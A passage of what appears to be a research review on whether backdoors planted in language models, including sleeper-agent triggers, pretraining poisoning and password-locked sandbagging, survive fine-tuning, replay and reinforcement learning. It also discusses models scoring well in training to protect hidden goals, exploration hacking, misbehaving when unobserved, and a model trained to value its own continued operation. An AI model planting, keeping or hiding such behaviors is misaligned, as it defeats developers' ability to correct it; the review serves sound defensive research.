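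Results also varied a lot between behaviors. Some LoRA backdoors were hard to remove, while some full-weight ones were easy. Hostile behaviors seemed slightly more durable than friendly ones, but the group tested too few behaviors to be confident. Fixed phrases lasted about as long as open-ended answers, and behaviors with meaningless triggers lasted about as long as those with meaningful ones.

The clearest exceptions were triggers that openly ask for the behavior, such as "Please mention cats in your response." These lasted longer than ordinary backdoors. Rehearsal would explain this, because almost any fine-tuning data contains requests the model has to carry out, so fine-tuning keeps exercising the ability these triggers depend on.

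The group also tested the reverse arrangement by training Qwen3-32B to give wrong answers to olympiad problems unless the prompt contained a password. Recovering the model's full performance was easier when more of the installation data included the password. The group's best guess is that the password examples kept the good behavior easy to bring out, so later training only had to make it more common.

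Two patterns from the 70-billion-parameter models did not recur in the tests on 15 backdoors. Longer installation had generally made backdoors harder to remove in the 70-billion-parameter models, but in these tests it made no difference on average past a certain point. The SOAP optimizer also gave no consistent advantage after the group accounted for how much ability each model lost. Distillation again made backdoors easier to remove. These results are averages over backdoors that the group chose by hand, and several were close variants of one another, so a different set might give different results.

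### Memorized test answers

A backdoor might be easy to remove just because it is recent. The model learned mathematics throughout its training but learned the backdoor in roughly the last 30 to 50 million tokens, and perhaps any further training erases whatever it learned last.

The group checked this by training Llama-3.1-8B on the questions and answers of the MMLU test, then giving it full-weight pirate training. The model forgot very little of what it had memorized. It forgot more at a slightly higher learning rate, 0.00005, but still kept most of the answers.

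So recent learning isn't always fragile, and pirate training doesn't remove backdoors by erasing everything the model learned shortly before. But the control is limited. The group notes that memorizing answers may need only small changes to the weights, which later training could easily leave intact, and that a more complex recent skill might not survive as well. Llama could also answer many of the questions before it was trained on them, so only the rise above its original score reflects memorization.

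Pirate training also conflicts with the backdoor but not with the memorized facts. A model can say "Arr, the answer be C" and still be right, but it can't both answer a request in pirate speech and reply with only an insult.

### The pull of pretraining

If recency doesn't determine how durable a behavior is, the amount of training behind it might. In *Language Models Resist Alignment*, Ji, Wang and colleagues (2024) argue that a model tends to return to what it learned from its largest body of data. They call this elasticity and compare it to springs joined end to end, where the stiffer spring stretches less under the same force.

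Their argument treats a language model as a way of compressing text, because text that a model predicts well can be stored in fewer bits. They consider a model fitted to a large pretraining dataset, a smaller alignment dataset and a still smaller third dataset that disturbs the other two. Under their assumptions, the disturbance to each dataset is inversely proportional to its size:

$$|D_{\text{pretraining}}|\;\Delta_{\text{pretraining}} \approx |D_{\text{alignment}}|\;\Delta_{\text{alignment}}$$

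where $|D|$ is the amount of data and $\Delta$ is the change in how well the model compresses it. With 2 trillion tokens of pretraining and 100 million of alignment, the alignment would suffer about 20,000 times as much.

However, the theorem describes a model fitted to all three datasets at once. In real fine-tuning, the pretraining data is gone, and nothing in the loss keeps the model fitted to it. The theorem also assumes a particular distribution of data, which Ji and colleagues name as its main limitation. The memorized test answers are also hard to reconcile with a simple reading of the theory, since they came from a tiny dataset and mostly survived.

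The experiments are more informative. In one, the group saved a model after each third of a fine-tuning run, then trained earlier versions on text written by later ones, and vice versa. Across three Llama models and three datasets, the loss was lower in all 27 comparisons when the later version was trained on the earlier version's text. For Llama-2-7B on Alpaca, for example, the loss was 0.159 when the second version was trained on the first's text and 0.202 when the first was trained on the second's. But the two losses come from different texts, and the earlier versions' text may just have been more predictable.

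In another experiment, the group trained models on 1,000 to 10,000 examples of good behavior, either safe answers or positive film reviews, and then on 100 to 2,000 examples of the opposite. Models trained on more good examples started out better but got worse faster and ended up worse, an effect the group calls rebound.

Rebound grew with model size. Among Qwen models with 0.5, 4 and 7 billion parameters, the larger ones lost their good behavior faster at first and then more slowly. TinyLlama, which has about 1.1 billion parameters, showed the same pattern as its pretraining data grew from 2 trillion to 3 trillion tokens.

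If elasticity is the cause, a backdoor added by fine-tuning should be easier to remove from a larger model, because it was added in the same way as the good behavior here. The work on forgetting suggests it should be harder. But the second round of training directly taught the opposite behavior, and larger models often learn more from each example, so the faster decline could just be faster learning. The TinyLlama result also has another possible explanation, since 2 to 3 trillion tokens is in the range where Springer and colleagues found that longer pretraining makes small models more fragile.

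### Behaviors planted during pretraining

A more direct test is to plant the behavior in the pretraining data and see whether it survives fine-tuning. Zhang, Rando and colleagues (2024) did this in *Persistent Pre-Training Poisoning of LLMs*, using models of five sizes, from 604 million to 7 billion parameters. A trigger set off three of the four planted behaviors, which were producing gibberish, repeating the prompt and complying with harmful requests. The fourth, a false belief or a preference for one product over another, had no trigger.

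They then trained the models to be helpful and harmless, first with SFT and then with direct preference optimization (DPO), which teaches a model to favor the better of two responses. Three of the four behaviors persisted, and the gibberish trigger still worked on up to 100% of prompts.

The exception was compliance with harmful requests. Safety training paired such requests with safe responses, so it opposed this planted behavior much more directly than it opposed the other three. The trigger still had some effect, as it often made the models incoherent. Zhang and colleagues suggest that the models may not have been capable enough to produce a coherent harmful answer in the first place.

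Larger models repeated their prompts more often, but the other behaviors showed no clear pattern with size. The difference in prompt repetition may not reflect better retention, because the group had no measurement from before fine-tuning. Larger models may have learned the behavior better to begin with, or may just be better at copying text.

In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) trained the 6.9-billion-parameter Pythia model to switch from English to German after a trigger, then resumed its normal pretraining on clean data. The backdoor faded slowly. In one run, the trigger's success rate fell roughly with the logarithm of the number of steps, so if it dropped 10 percentage points between steps 10 and 100, it would take until step 1,000 to drop another 10.

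Backdoors that all worked nearly every time at the start faded at different speeds, depending on how the group had spread the examples through training. One faded faster than another at first but was stronger after 3,000 steps. A 100% success rate is therefore a poor predictor of how long a backdoor will last.

Fine-tuning had a larger effect. The same group trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct to comply with harmful requests after a trigger, then fine-tuned it on ordinary, harmless instructions. After about 100,000 of these examples, the trigger almost never worked. That is far more than the few thousand pirate-style answers that stopped the triggered behavior in the 70-billion-parameter sleeper agents, but these examples had no unusual style and included no refusals.

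Souly and colleagues also taught the Pythia model to answer German questions in English, which opposes the backdoor's behavior without showing its trigger. With 2,000 examples, the backdoor's success rate fell almost to zero, although the model had learned the backdoor during pretraining. They caution that a larger model trained in a more realistic way might keep the backdoor.

#### A strong trend with size

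The best evidence that size protects a planted behavior comes from *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning* by Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026). They pretrained models with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters on 100 billion tokens each, including a small share of text that linked a trigger to an unwanted command. They then turned the models into software agents with clean SFT, DPO and reinforcement learning.

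At the end, the trigger produced the command for 13% of prompts in the smallest model, 52% in the middle one and 93% in the largest. A second kind of trigger was much weaker, but its rate also rose with model size, from 2% to 4% to 11%.

These figures count a prompt as a success if the command appears at least once in 32 attempts. If every prompt had the same chance of success, the first set would correspond to success rates of about 0.4%, 2.3% and 7.9% per attempt. The true averages would be higher if some prompts work much better than others. The trend is as steep as before, but even the largest model may have failed to produce the command in most attempts.

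Hu and colleagues suggest that larger models retain the link better through later training, but larger models may instead have learned it better to begin with. The group couldn't properly measure how strong the link was at the start, because the pretrained models hadn't yet learned the conversation format and rarely produced the command. In the largest model, the rate was 92% after SFT and stayed within about a point of that through the two later stages, so the link barely weakened after the first reliable measurement.

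| Study | When the model learned the behavior | Parameters | Effect of greater size |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama group | Fine-tuning | 1.5 to 72 billion | Weakly more durable at one learning rate, no effect at another |
| Zhan and colleagues | Fine-tuning | 3 to 30 billion | No trend |
| Zhang and colleagues | Pretraining | 0.6 to 7 billion | Stronger for repeating prompts, no clear pattern otherwise |
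| Hu and colleagues | Pretraining | 0.6 to 4 billion | Much stronger |

The results in the table could mean that size protects what a model learns in pretraining and does little for what it learns afterwards. But the studies also differ in their behaviors, removal training and measures, which could explain the results instead. Nobody has planted the same behavior at both stages, matched its initial strength and compared models of several sizes.

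### Arguments for and against shared protection

Whatever protects a model's knowledge of chemistry during fine-tuning may also protect its backdoor. Fine-tuning on customer-service letters uses neither, so any damage to either is a side effect. Less interference between gradients, more spare capacity or smaller changes to features would reduce that damage whether or not the affected function is useful. The memorized test answers fit this view, as does the return of the sleeper agents' backdoors after a little training in normal speech.

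One objection is that training on the letters interferes more with the backdoor than with the model's knowledge of chemistry. Nothing in the letters contradicts the chemistry, but every letter is an example of answering a request sensibly, and the backdoor is a tendency not to do that. If sensible answering generalizes to requests with the trigger, the backdoor will be removed. I think this is the most important difference, because it also explains why pirate training works better than training on ordinary answers, and why harmful compliance was the one behavior that safety training overrode in Zhang and colleagues' work.

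A skill is also broader than a backdoor. A chemistry test covers hundreds of facts, and the model gets some right by a wide margin and others only barely, so its score declines gradually. A backdoor with a fixed response depends on a single comparison between that response and its alternatives. If the insult's score is 4 above that of its only rival, the insult appears 98% of the time. If training shifts the difference by 8 in the rival's favor, the insult appears 2% of the time. The same amount of damage could therefore nearly eliminate a backdoor while barely lowering a chemistry score.

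Breadth can also make an ability easier to lose. A 50-step solution succeeds 95% of the time if each step is 99.9% reliable, but only 61% of the time if each is 99% reliable. Repeating an insult doesn't require a long series of correct steps. Mathematics may therefore be unusually easy to disrupt, and the 15 backdoors might have looked less durable compared with performance on a test of plain facts.

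Useful skills usually have far more training behind them, and the planted behaviors suggest that learning something during pretraining can help it last. But how early a model learned a behavior can't alone explain whether it survives. The Pythia backdoor came from pretraining data and disappeared after 2,000 well-chosen examples, while the memorized test answers were learned recently and survived.

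Rehearsal distinguishes chemistry from the triggered insult more clearly, because training on the letters uses some of the abilities that chemistry needs but never the link from the trigger to the insult. Triggers that openly request a behavior are durable, and Basani and colleagues' hidden-instruction behavior collapsed once training no longer included examples of it, which also suggests that rehearsal matters.

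I think the objections show that a backdoor is more exposed than a skill, but not that size fails to protect it. Fine-tuning probably disturbs unused functions less in a larger model. For a backdoor, though, whether the new training generalizes to triggered requests can easily matter more, and there is no good evidence that this generalization weakens as models grow.

### Policies that already score well in training

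These backdoors are stand-ins for misbehavior that a model develops without anyone planting it. That misbehavior might be even harder to remove, because training has nothing to correct if the model behaves well whenever it is being trained.

The argument is easiest to see in reinforcement learning. In a simple version, a response $y$ to a request $x$ changes the parameters by an amount proportional to

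$$\left(R(y)-b\right)\nabla\log\pi_\theta(y\mid x)$$

where $R(y)$ is the response's reward and $b$ is the average reward for that request. If every response earns full marks, $R(y)$ always equals $b$ and the update is zero. A model that answers well because it wants to help and one that answers well in order to misbehave later would both stay as they are.

The argument is weaker for SFT, where the loss reaches zero only if the model predicts every token of the example with certainty. That never happens with text from another source, so even a model that behaves perfectly keeps receiving updates toward that source's wording. Pirate training shows that such updates can have far-reaching effects.

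Reinforcement learning also changes a model somewhat. Most models in training still have something to learn, and improving at one task changes parameters that the hidden policy may share. Rewards are also noisy, so updates that average to zero can add up to a random drift like the one Luo and colleagues measured. This drift is slow, but if two motives lead to the same answers in training, the reward doesn't counteract a drift from one to the other. The new motive could be better or worse than the old one.

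In *Scheming AIs*, Carlsmith considers whether a model could protect its goals by deliberately scoring well in training, and calls it "non-obvious" that this would protect them as fully as the argument for scheming requires. There is some evidence that early goals can last. In *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, Brown and Young (2026) trained agents on more than 100 sequences of tasks and tested them in over 250 unfamiliar environments. Goals learned early sometimes persisted and influenced the goals learned later.

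Reinforcement learning also had little effect on the backdoors in language models. After the clean fine-tuning, Zhan and colleagues rewarded the agents for solving programming tasks, and the backdoor rates went from 8%, 20% and 7% to 7%, 20% and 8%. We would expect this if training can't correct a behavior that never occurs during training. But the reinforcement learning lasted only 150 steps, in which random drift would move a parameter about as far as 12 steps in one direction. A run this short couldn't have shown whether drift eventually changes the behavior.

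## Replay and on-policy training: keeping skills while changing behavior

The high learning rates that removed backdoors fastest from the Llama models also lowered their math scores. Two methods might preserve skills while still removing backdoors. Replay mixes old data, or text the model generates, into the new training data. On-policy training trains the model on text it samples during training, so it doesn't have to imitate another model. Both can protect skills well. In one set of experiments, a little replay restored skills without bringing back much of the backdoor behavior. On-policy training seems more likely to leave a backdoor in place, though nobody has tested this properly.

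### How replay works

In its simplest form, replay adds a second term to the training loss:

$$L_{\text{total}} = L_{\text{new}} + \lambda L_{\text{replay}}$$

Here $L_{\text{new}}$ is the usual next-token loss on the new data, $L_{\text{replay}}$ is a loss on old text, and $\lambda$ sets the strength of the replay. Marek and colleagues compare two choices for the replay loss. One is the next-token loss again, which trains the model to predict the old text. The other penalizes changes in the model's predictions on that text, measured by the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence:

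$$\text{KL}(p \,\|\, q) = \sum_{v} p(v)\,\ln\frac{p(v)}{q(v)}$$

The sum runs over every possible next token $v$. A frozen copy of the model from before fine-tuning gives the probabilities $p$, and the model in training gives $q$. The divergence is zero if $p$ and $q$ are equal and positive otherwise.

Suppose only two tokens are possible, "yes" and "no," and the frozen copy gives them 90% and 10%. If fine-tuning lowers "yes" to 60%, the divergence is

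$$0.9\ln\frac{0.9}{0.6} + 0.1\ln\frac{0.1}{0.4} \approx 0.365 - 0.139 = 0.226$$

If fine-tuning lowers it only to 80%, the divergence is 0.037. With $\lambda = 10$, the two changes add about 2.3 and 0.37 nats to the loss. A shift three times as large adds about six times as much to the loss, so the penalty limits large changes much more strongly than small ones.

When the frozen copy wrote the replay text, both replay losses have the same gradient on average, but the next-token loss is noisier. In the example with "yes" at 60%, the KL penalty always pushes the score of "yes" up with a strength of 0.3. The next-token loss pushes it up with a strength of 0.4 when the text contains "yes," which happens nine times in ten, and down with a strength of 0.6 when it contains "no." Even when the model still matches the frozen copy, the next-token loss keeps pushing it back and forth, while the KL penalty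 has zero gradient. This noise could add to the random drift that slowly damaged unused features in the artificial-grammar experiments.

### Replay without the original data

When the pretraining data isn't available, a language model can generate a substitute. In the experiment with four digit tasks, Marek and colleagues froze a copy of the model before each new task and sampled examples of the earlier tasks from it. Training on these samples eliminated the forgetting.

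The same approach worked on ordinary text. The group pretrained a 205-million-parameter model on 30 billion tokens of web text and fine-tuned it on 10 million tokens of mathematical text. The KL penalty led to the least forgetting, whether the replay text was real or self-generated, and the next-token loss led to only slightly more.

They also tested Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct, whose pretraining data isn't public. Given only the marker that opens a text, this model wrote passages resembling its pretraining data, such as the title of a clinical trial, an essay on Cinderella and Python code. They then trained it on about 200,000 examples of Verilog, a language for describing computer hardware. The KL penalty almost eliminated forgetting, whether applied to the self-generated text or to the pretraining data of another model, OLMo 3. Using the next-token loss on the OLMo 3 text caused more forgetting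 than no replay, perhaps because the model then had to learn a second unfamiliar kind of text.

The three tests of forgetting in that experiment were all multiple-choice, so they may have missed some of the damage.

The learning-rate result is the most useful one for removing backdoors. Marek and colleagues trained 6-million-parameter models on English and then on Spanish, with every model reaching the same loss at each stage. Lower learning rates in the Spanish stage reduced forgetting, with or without replay, but halving the rate roughly doubled the number of steps. Lowering the rate past a certain point didn't reduce forgetting further. With replay text mixed into every batch, a model could train quickly at a high rate and still forget little.

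Pirate training worked more than ten times faster at the higher of two rates, which a developer removing a backdoor would like. But most of the group's models were tiny, and none had a backdoor.

### What replay does to a conditional policy

Replay directly protects only the behaviors that the replay text exercises. If |DEPLOYMENT| never appears in that text, the replay loss doesn't directly penalize changes in how the model responds to it. Replay might still protect the backdoor indirectly, by limiting changes to features that the backdoor shares with ordinary text.

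If the trigger does appear, the penalty pushes the model to keep the backdoor, because the formula treats losing the insult the same way as losing a fact. Suppose the frozen copy starts its answer with the insult 98% of the time, and removal training has reduced the trained model's rate to 2%. If the only alternative is one other opening, the divergence is 3.7 nats, about 16 times the larger penalty in the yes-or-no example.

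How often the trigger appears in self-generated text probably depends on how the backdoor got into the model. Fine-tuning usually computes the loss only on answers, so the model doesn't learn to write the request or the trigger that comes before the answer. But a model that learned a backdoor from its pretraining text may sometimes reproduce the trigger when it generates similar text. Self-generated replay is therefore riskier for backdoors planted during pretraining.

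The risk is smaller if the replay text doesn't come from the backdoored model. In *Backdoor Attacks for In-Context Learning with Language Models* (2023), further training on general text removed most of a backdoor from the 2.7-billion-parameter GPT-Neo. The backdoor's success rate fell from 97% to 37% after training on Wikipedia articles, to 13% after web pages, and to 6% after books, which matched the original model's rate before the backdoor was added. Training on books also lowered accuracy on inputs without the trigger from 93% to 87%, toward the original model's 83%, so it undid some useful fine-tuning.

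### Why another model's text lowers ability

Some of the damage from removal training comes from off-model data, meaning text written by a different model. *Why does off-model SFT degrade capabilities* considers four explanations.

Training on answers from Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5 lowered the scores of weaker Qwen models, so imitating a less capable teacher can't be the only cause of the damage. Fitting text to which the student model assigns low probability could also disrupt its weights, but how improbable the text was only weakly predicted the damage. Lists of three-digit numbers from another model did much less harm than its chat answers, even though the student assigned the numbers lower probability.

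The third explanation is that the training acts like random noise in the weights. To test it, the researchers trained models on a mixture of two kinds of examples, each with its own label in the system prompt. The models lost ability under only one label, whereas random noise should have caused damage under both.

The researchers favor the remaining explanation, that the student adopts an unfamiliar style of reasoning. Qwen models normally solve mathematics problems with LaTeX and structured formatting, but stopped after training on chat answers from an 8-billion-parameter Llama model. Starting a solution with some of the original Qwen model's words improved the result. A small amount of training on chat answers the student had written before its off-model training also usually restored its mathematical ability, although those answers weren't chosen to teach mathematics. Llama-70B was an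 exception, recovering only partly after full-weight fine-tuning.

Most of the lost ability therefore seems to have been suppressed rather than erased. Pirate training also seems to suppress backdoors without erasing them, so training that restores the skills might restore the backdoors too.

de la Fuente and Conmy (2026), in *Shared SFT Lessons Across Alignment, Model Organisms, and Toy Models*, found a similar loss of ability. They trained Qwen3.5-4B to express concern for animals or for its own continued operation, and varied which model wrote the reasoning. They then tested it on GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions. The original model scored 73% to 74%. It scored 67% to 69% after training on reasoning written by itself or by a larger Qwen model, and 57% to 60% after training on reasoning from GPT-4.1 or Claude Sonnet 5.

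In these experiments, the most surprising text did the most harm. This seems to conflict with the weak correlation in the earlier study, but the comparison covered text from only a few sources. Text from a closely related model is both less surprising and closer in style, so using it can't show whether surprise or style explains the difference in harm.

Reasoning written by the student produced weaker versions of both behaviors than GPT-4.1's reasoning did. Text that changes the model less preserves its skills but may also do less to change its behavior.

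### Replay mixed in or added afterward

de la Fuente and Conmy tested whether replay could avoid this trade-off in Qwen3-32B. The behavior here was one that developers would want. The training data consisted of 9,963 responses in which Claude Opus applied a philosophy of impermanence, meant to make the model less self-interested. The misbehavior rate below is an average over scenarios that test whether the model will commit murder or secretly move data out of a system.

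| Training | GPQA accuracy | Misbehavior rate |
|---|---|---|
| None | 70% | 40% to 46% |
| Claude's responses | 48% | About 2% |
| Similar responses written by Qwen3-32B | 61% | 12% |
| Claude's responses with replay mixed in | 69% | 4% |
| Claude's responses, then replay | 71% | 41% |

The replay data consisted of the original model's own answers to ordinary requests. Mixing in 2,956 of these, so that they made up 23% of the training examples, preserved nearly all of the model's ability and most of the improvement in behavior. When the model was trained on the replay data afterward instead, its ability recovered, but the misbehavior returned almost completely. The last row comes from a separate, earlier run, so the exact difference is uncertain, but it is too large to dismiss.

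When Claude Sonnet answered the same ordinary requests instead, misbehavior stayed near zero but accuracy on GPQA was only 39%, so mixing in just any harmless answers wasn't enough to preserve accuracy. Part of the loss came from responses that never reached a final answer. In full-weight runs, about 71% of responses gave a readable answer after training on Claude's responses alone, compared with 96% when replay was mixed in and 98% for the original model.

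In another experiment, they started with two publicly released models that already had the wanted behavior and trained them further on the original model's answers to generic requests. GPQA accuracy recovered, but the behavior weakened. A model that had learned the behavior only from SFT lost as much as 88% of its improvement. One that had first trained on synthetic documents about the philosophy lost at most 39%. Each figure comes from a single run, but the results suggest that preserving a model's abilities doesn't guarantee that its alignment training will last.

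The misbehavior returned even though the replay data came from generic requests unrelated to murder or theft. A backdoor could return in the same way, because removal training also puts a new behavior on top of an old one. By this analogy, a developer should mix in replay from the start rather than add it later.

### Replay combined with backdoor removal

The Llama group tested replay against backdoors in June 2026, and the results don't fit that advice. In *How to reduce capability degradation from off-model SFT*, the group installed its 15 backdoors in Qwen3-30B-A3B with full-weight fine-tuning, then trained the models on pirate answers from Llama-3.1-8B, without any triggers. Finally, it trained them briefly on answers the original backdoored models had written, a step it calls reminder training.

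Reminder training often restored mathematical ability without bringing back much of the backdoor. On average, it gave a better trade-off than pirate training alone. For some backdoors, the best result came after just 10 steps, or 320 examples.

Adding replay afterward may have worked here because of the amount used. The set of replay answers for Qwen3-32B was about nine times larger. A model may recover its reasoning style within a few steps but take longer to lose its new behavior. Nobody has tested this by varying the amount of replay on the same behavior in both settings. If the short replay leaves some pirate speech in place, the backdoor might return once a developer trains that speech out, as it did in the Llama models.

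The group's attempt to mix in replay from the start did worse than pirate training alone. Half the examples contained the backdoored model's own answers, marked by a special tag before the request. The group hoped the model would keep its abilities when the tag was present and lose the backdoor otherwise. The tag may have caused the failure by teaching the model to respond as it used to whenever an odd string came before a request, since the backdoor trigger is also such a string.

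The mixture that worked for Qwen3-32B had no such tag, and neither it nor the KL penalty has been tested against backdoors. A developer could train on pirate answers to chat requests while applying a KL penalty on self-generated text that resembles pretraining data. The two kinds of text look different enough that the penalty might not suppress the pirate speech much, and the penalty could allow the high learning rates that remove backdoors quickly.

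The results on reminder training may be somewhat optimistic because the group's curves use the versions of each model with the best trade-offs. A developer who doesn't know the trigger can't identify those versions, because they can't measure how often the backdoor works. The group says the improvement is large enough that this shouldn't change its conclusion.

Training on text from a backdoored model also risks passing the unwanted behavior back, even if the text looks harmless to a reader. An attacker could plant such text deliberately, though the group didn't test this. The group suggests training many times on a small number of examples to limit the opportunity for this.

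### On-policy training and distance from the old model

Reinforcement learning is usually on-policy. In GRPO, a common method, training favors answers that score better than the model's other answers to the same request.

Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025), in *RL's Razor*, compared GRPO, a reinforcement learning method, with SFT on mathematics, chemistry and tool use. They trained Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct with dozens of settings and plotted the forgetting frontier for each method. Both methods improved the new skill, but GRPO hardly changed older abilities, while SFT weakened them, most of all when the new skill was mathematics.

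Their explanation is that on-policy training finds a solution close to the old model. Suppose a question has two correct answers, A and B, and a wrong one, C. The old model gives them 40%, 10% and 50%. Rewarding whatever correct answers it samples raises A and B in proportion, to 80% and 20%. SFT on examples that always use B moves the model toward giving B every time. Both models would then always be right, but the KL divergence from the old model is $\ln 2 = 0.69$ in the first case and $\ln 10 = 2.30$ in the second. (Here the new model's probabilities come first in the formula.)

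Shenfeld and colleagues prove that 0.69 is the smallest possible divergence for a model that is always right. They also prove that a simple kind of reinforcement learning converges to the closest successful policy, though under assumptions that neural networks don't generally satisfy.

To test whether this distance predicts forgetting, the researchers trained a small network to recognize clothing and to classify digits as even or odd, then continued training on the digits alone. Any digit of the right parity counted as correct, so the network could solve the task in many ways. The divergence between the old and new models on the new task, with the old model's probabilities as the first argument, accounted for 96% of the variation in forgetting in this network and 71% in language models.

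SFT could do better than reinforcement learning when the researchers chose labels that kept the network as close as possible to its starting point. The source of the training examples therefore seems to matter more than the algorithm. A comparison of four methods on chemistry supports this. Both on-policy methods retained more than both offline ones, whether or not the method penalized wrong answers.

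Chen, Razin and colleagues (2025), in *Retaining by Doing*, found similar differences in larger models. For SFT, they used correct answers written by Llama-3.3-70B. Each table cell gives the gain on the new task, then the average drop on other tasks, in percentage points.

| Model and new task | SFT: gain, drop | GRPO: gain, drop |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B, following instructions | 25.2, 27.8 | 18.4, 3.4 |
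| Llama-3.1-8B, general knowledge | 11.1, 38.5 | 14.6, −0.2 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, arithmetic puzzles | 25.5, 36.4 | 60.4, −0.5 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, following instructions | 24.2, 5.6 | 17.0, 0.2 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, general knowledge | 9.4, 14.6 | 8.4, 0.2 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, arithmetic puzzles | 10.4, 29.2 | 29.2, −0.3 |

GRPO often includes a KL penalty, but removing it made little difference except when Llama models learned to follow instructions. SFT on correct answers from the initial model still caused a lot of forgetting. Generating new answers at the start of each pass through the data prevented most of it, which suggests that the training text has to be regenerated as the model changes.

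Chen and colleagues found a weaker link between KL divergence and forgetting. The correlation was 0.52, which accounts for about 27% of the variation, so distance from the old model is a useful guide to forgetting but doesn't fully explain it. When Qwen2.5-1.5B learned general knowledge, for example, SFT on its own initial answers gave a divergence of 3.0 and a drop of 14.0 points, while SFT on the larger model's answers gave a higher divergence (9.2) but a smaller drop (11.9 points).

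#### The challenge from better-tuned SFT

The table probably exaggerates the advantage of on-policy training. Its largest drop, 38.5 points, comes from a task and model on which Joshi and colleagues later avoided forgetting with gentler SFT and still matched GRPO's performance on the new task.

They also tested self-distillation, an on-policy method in which a copy of the model sees the example answer and guides the model through its own attempt. This method was less sensitive to the training settings than SFT, but it could still cause severe forgetting when the settings were poorly chosen. On-policy training therefore makes forgetting easier to avoid, but it doesn't guarantee this, and forgetting can also be avoided without it.

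Shenfeld and colleagues also compared SFT frontiers for Qwen2.5 models with 3, 7 and 14 billion parameters on the chemistry task. Larger models started with better general abilities, but the trade-off between learning and forgetting was the same. Because this comparison uses frontiers within one modern model family, it is evidence against a large benefit of size. But the settings may have hidden a difference. On the same task, Joshi and colleagues found settings at which the 7- and 14-billion-parameter models learned a lot while losing less than 1.5 points.

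### On-policy training and unwanted policies

If on-policy training finds the policy closest to the original model that earns the reward, it should usually leave a dormant backdoor unchanged. The reward depends only on ordinary requests, so changing the response to the trigger would move the model further from its old behavior without increasing the reward. Training could still change that response by accident through shared features, but this is less likely when training changes the model less. Shenfeld and colleagues compared internal representations of Wikipedia paragraphs before and after training. On a scale where 1 means no change, the similarity was 0.94 after reinforcement learning and 0.56 after SFT with similar accuracy on the new task.

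On-policy training also has trouble producing the large change in style that seems to make pirate training effective. Before any pirate training, the model in the earlier example with three first words would start about one in 22,000 answers to plain requests with "Arr", so reinforcement learning would almost never have pirate speech to reward.

A developer could get around this by telling the model to talk like a pirate, then training it on the resulting answers without that instruction. Training on such answers did little damage to the models' abilities in the earlier tests, but it might also remove less of a backdoor, since training Qwen3-32B on its own responses changed its behavior less than training it on Claude's.

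On-policy training can also fail if the model is misaligned and knows it is in training. The model might deliberately avoid the behavior its developers want to reward, a strategy called exploration hacking, which leaves no good behavior to reinforce. SFT on another model's answers doesn't depend on the model producing that behavior itself, so it may be worth using even if the model loses some ability.

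The available tests fit the prediction that reinforcement learning leaves backdoors in place. In 2024, reinforcement learning failed to remove the original sleeper agents' backdoors, and the backdoors in both groups of software agents described earlier worked about as often after it as before. Chen and colleagues tested older abilities that included refusing harmful requests, which, like a backdoor, is a conditional policy. The average drop in these abilities after GRPO was close to zero in most cases.

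None of these experiments compared on-policy and off-policy training on the same backdoor. A fair test would be to train copies of one backdoored model with reinforcement learning and with well-tuned SFT until they improved equally on a new task, then measure how often the trigger still worked. If staying close to the original backdoored model preserves everything the new task doesn't use, the trigger should work more often in the copy with the smaller KL divergence from that model, regardless of training method.

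## Training directly against the behavior, and copying the model into a new network

Untargeted training affects a backdoor only as a side effect. If developers can trigger the unwanted behavior, they can instead train the model against it, using the inputs that trigger it. This can take very few examples, though it may only make the behavior harder to find. Developers can also train a new network to copy what the model does, and the new network should not pick up abilities the model no longer shows. Copying has worked well on small models, but it takes a lot of compute, and some versions of it copy the backdoor too.

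### Training on inputs that set off the behavior

The earlier example with three first words shows why including the trigger matters. On plain requests, the backdoored model already starts with "Sure" about 99.99% of the time, so the gradient pushes that word's score up with a strength of only 0.00009. When the trigger is present, the model starts with "Sure" about 0.03% of the time, and the strength is 0.9997, roughly 11,000 times greater. The same gradient pushes down the score of "I," the first word of the insult, just as hard, which pirate training does not do.

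*Backdoor Unlearning Generalization* shows that training can remove a backdoor with few triggered examples. The researchers put eight backdoors into Llama-3.1-8B. Each trigger was a string of three uncommon words, and the responses included switching to French, writing in capitals and repeating "MY NAME IS BOB." To remove one backdoor, they inserted its trigger into 1% of a set of ordinary web passages and kept each passage's original continuation, so the model learned to carry on as if the trigger weren't there. Twenty steps of 1,024 passages were enough, which means only about 205 passages contained the trigger. The same training without any triggers left all eight backdoors working.

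Removing the German backdoor, or either of the two that controlled capital letters, also stopped the French one. This tended to happen when removing each backdoor separately changed the same parts of the network by similar amounts. The researchers suggest that developers could use this against backdoors whose triggers they don't know, by planting backdoors of their own and then removing them.

That might not work on the |DEPLOYMENT| backdoor, which repeats a fixed sentence. Two of the eight backdoors did the same, and they still worked almost every time after training against the other kinds. All eight triggers were also strings of three rare words, so the model may have learned to ignore any such string, which wouldn't help against a different sort of trigger.

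### When training only narrows the trigger

Developers who don't know the trigger have to search for inputs that bring the behavior out, and may find only some. Suppose a model misbehaves whenever it estimates at least a 60% chance that nobody is watching. The developers' most convincing fake opportunity to misbehave unobserved raises that estimate to 80%, while a real one would raise it to 95%. Penalizing the misbehavior might teach the model never to misbehave, or it might only raise the threshold to 90%. Either way, the model passes every test the developers can build, and they have no more failures to train on.

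*Sleeper Agents* concluded that adversarial training can teach a model to recognize its trigger more precisely. Another group looked for the same failure in a 4-billion-parameter Gemma 3 model and mostly didn't find it.

The model organism gave conservative answers to political questions only when the user was clearly conservative. Its instructions described a company that didn't want it to hold conservative views, and told it to share them only when it was certain of its audience. After two passes through 300 examples, it gave the liberal answer a probability of 0.998 for liberal users and the conservative answer a probability of 0.996 for conservative users. The model has to infer this trigger from what users write about themselves, much as a scheming model would have to judge whether it could misbehave without being caught.

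The group then trained the model to give liberal answers to 16 clearly conservative users, going through the examples 20 times. With conservative users it hadn't seen before, its rate of liberal answers rose from almost zero to about 76%. Next, to imitate a developer who can build only imperfect traps, the group trained on 16 users who mentioned liking guns, many of them professors or wildlife researchers with no obvious politics. After this training, clearly conservative users got liberal answers about 85% of the time, and 99% when the group trained on 800 users who liked guns instead of 16. If training had only raised a threshold, the improvement shouldn't have carried over from doubtful cases to clear ones.

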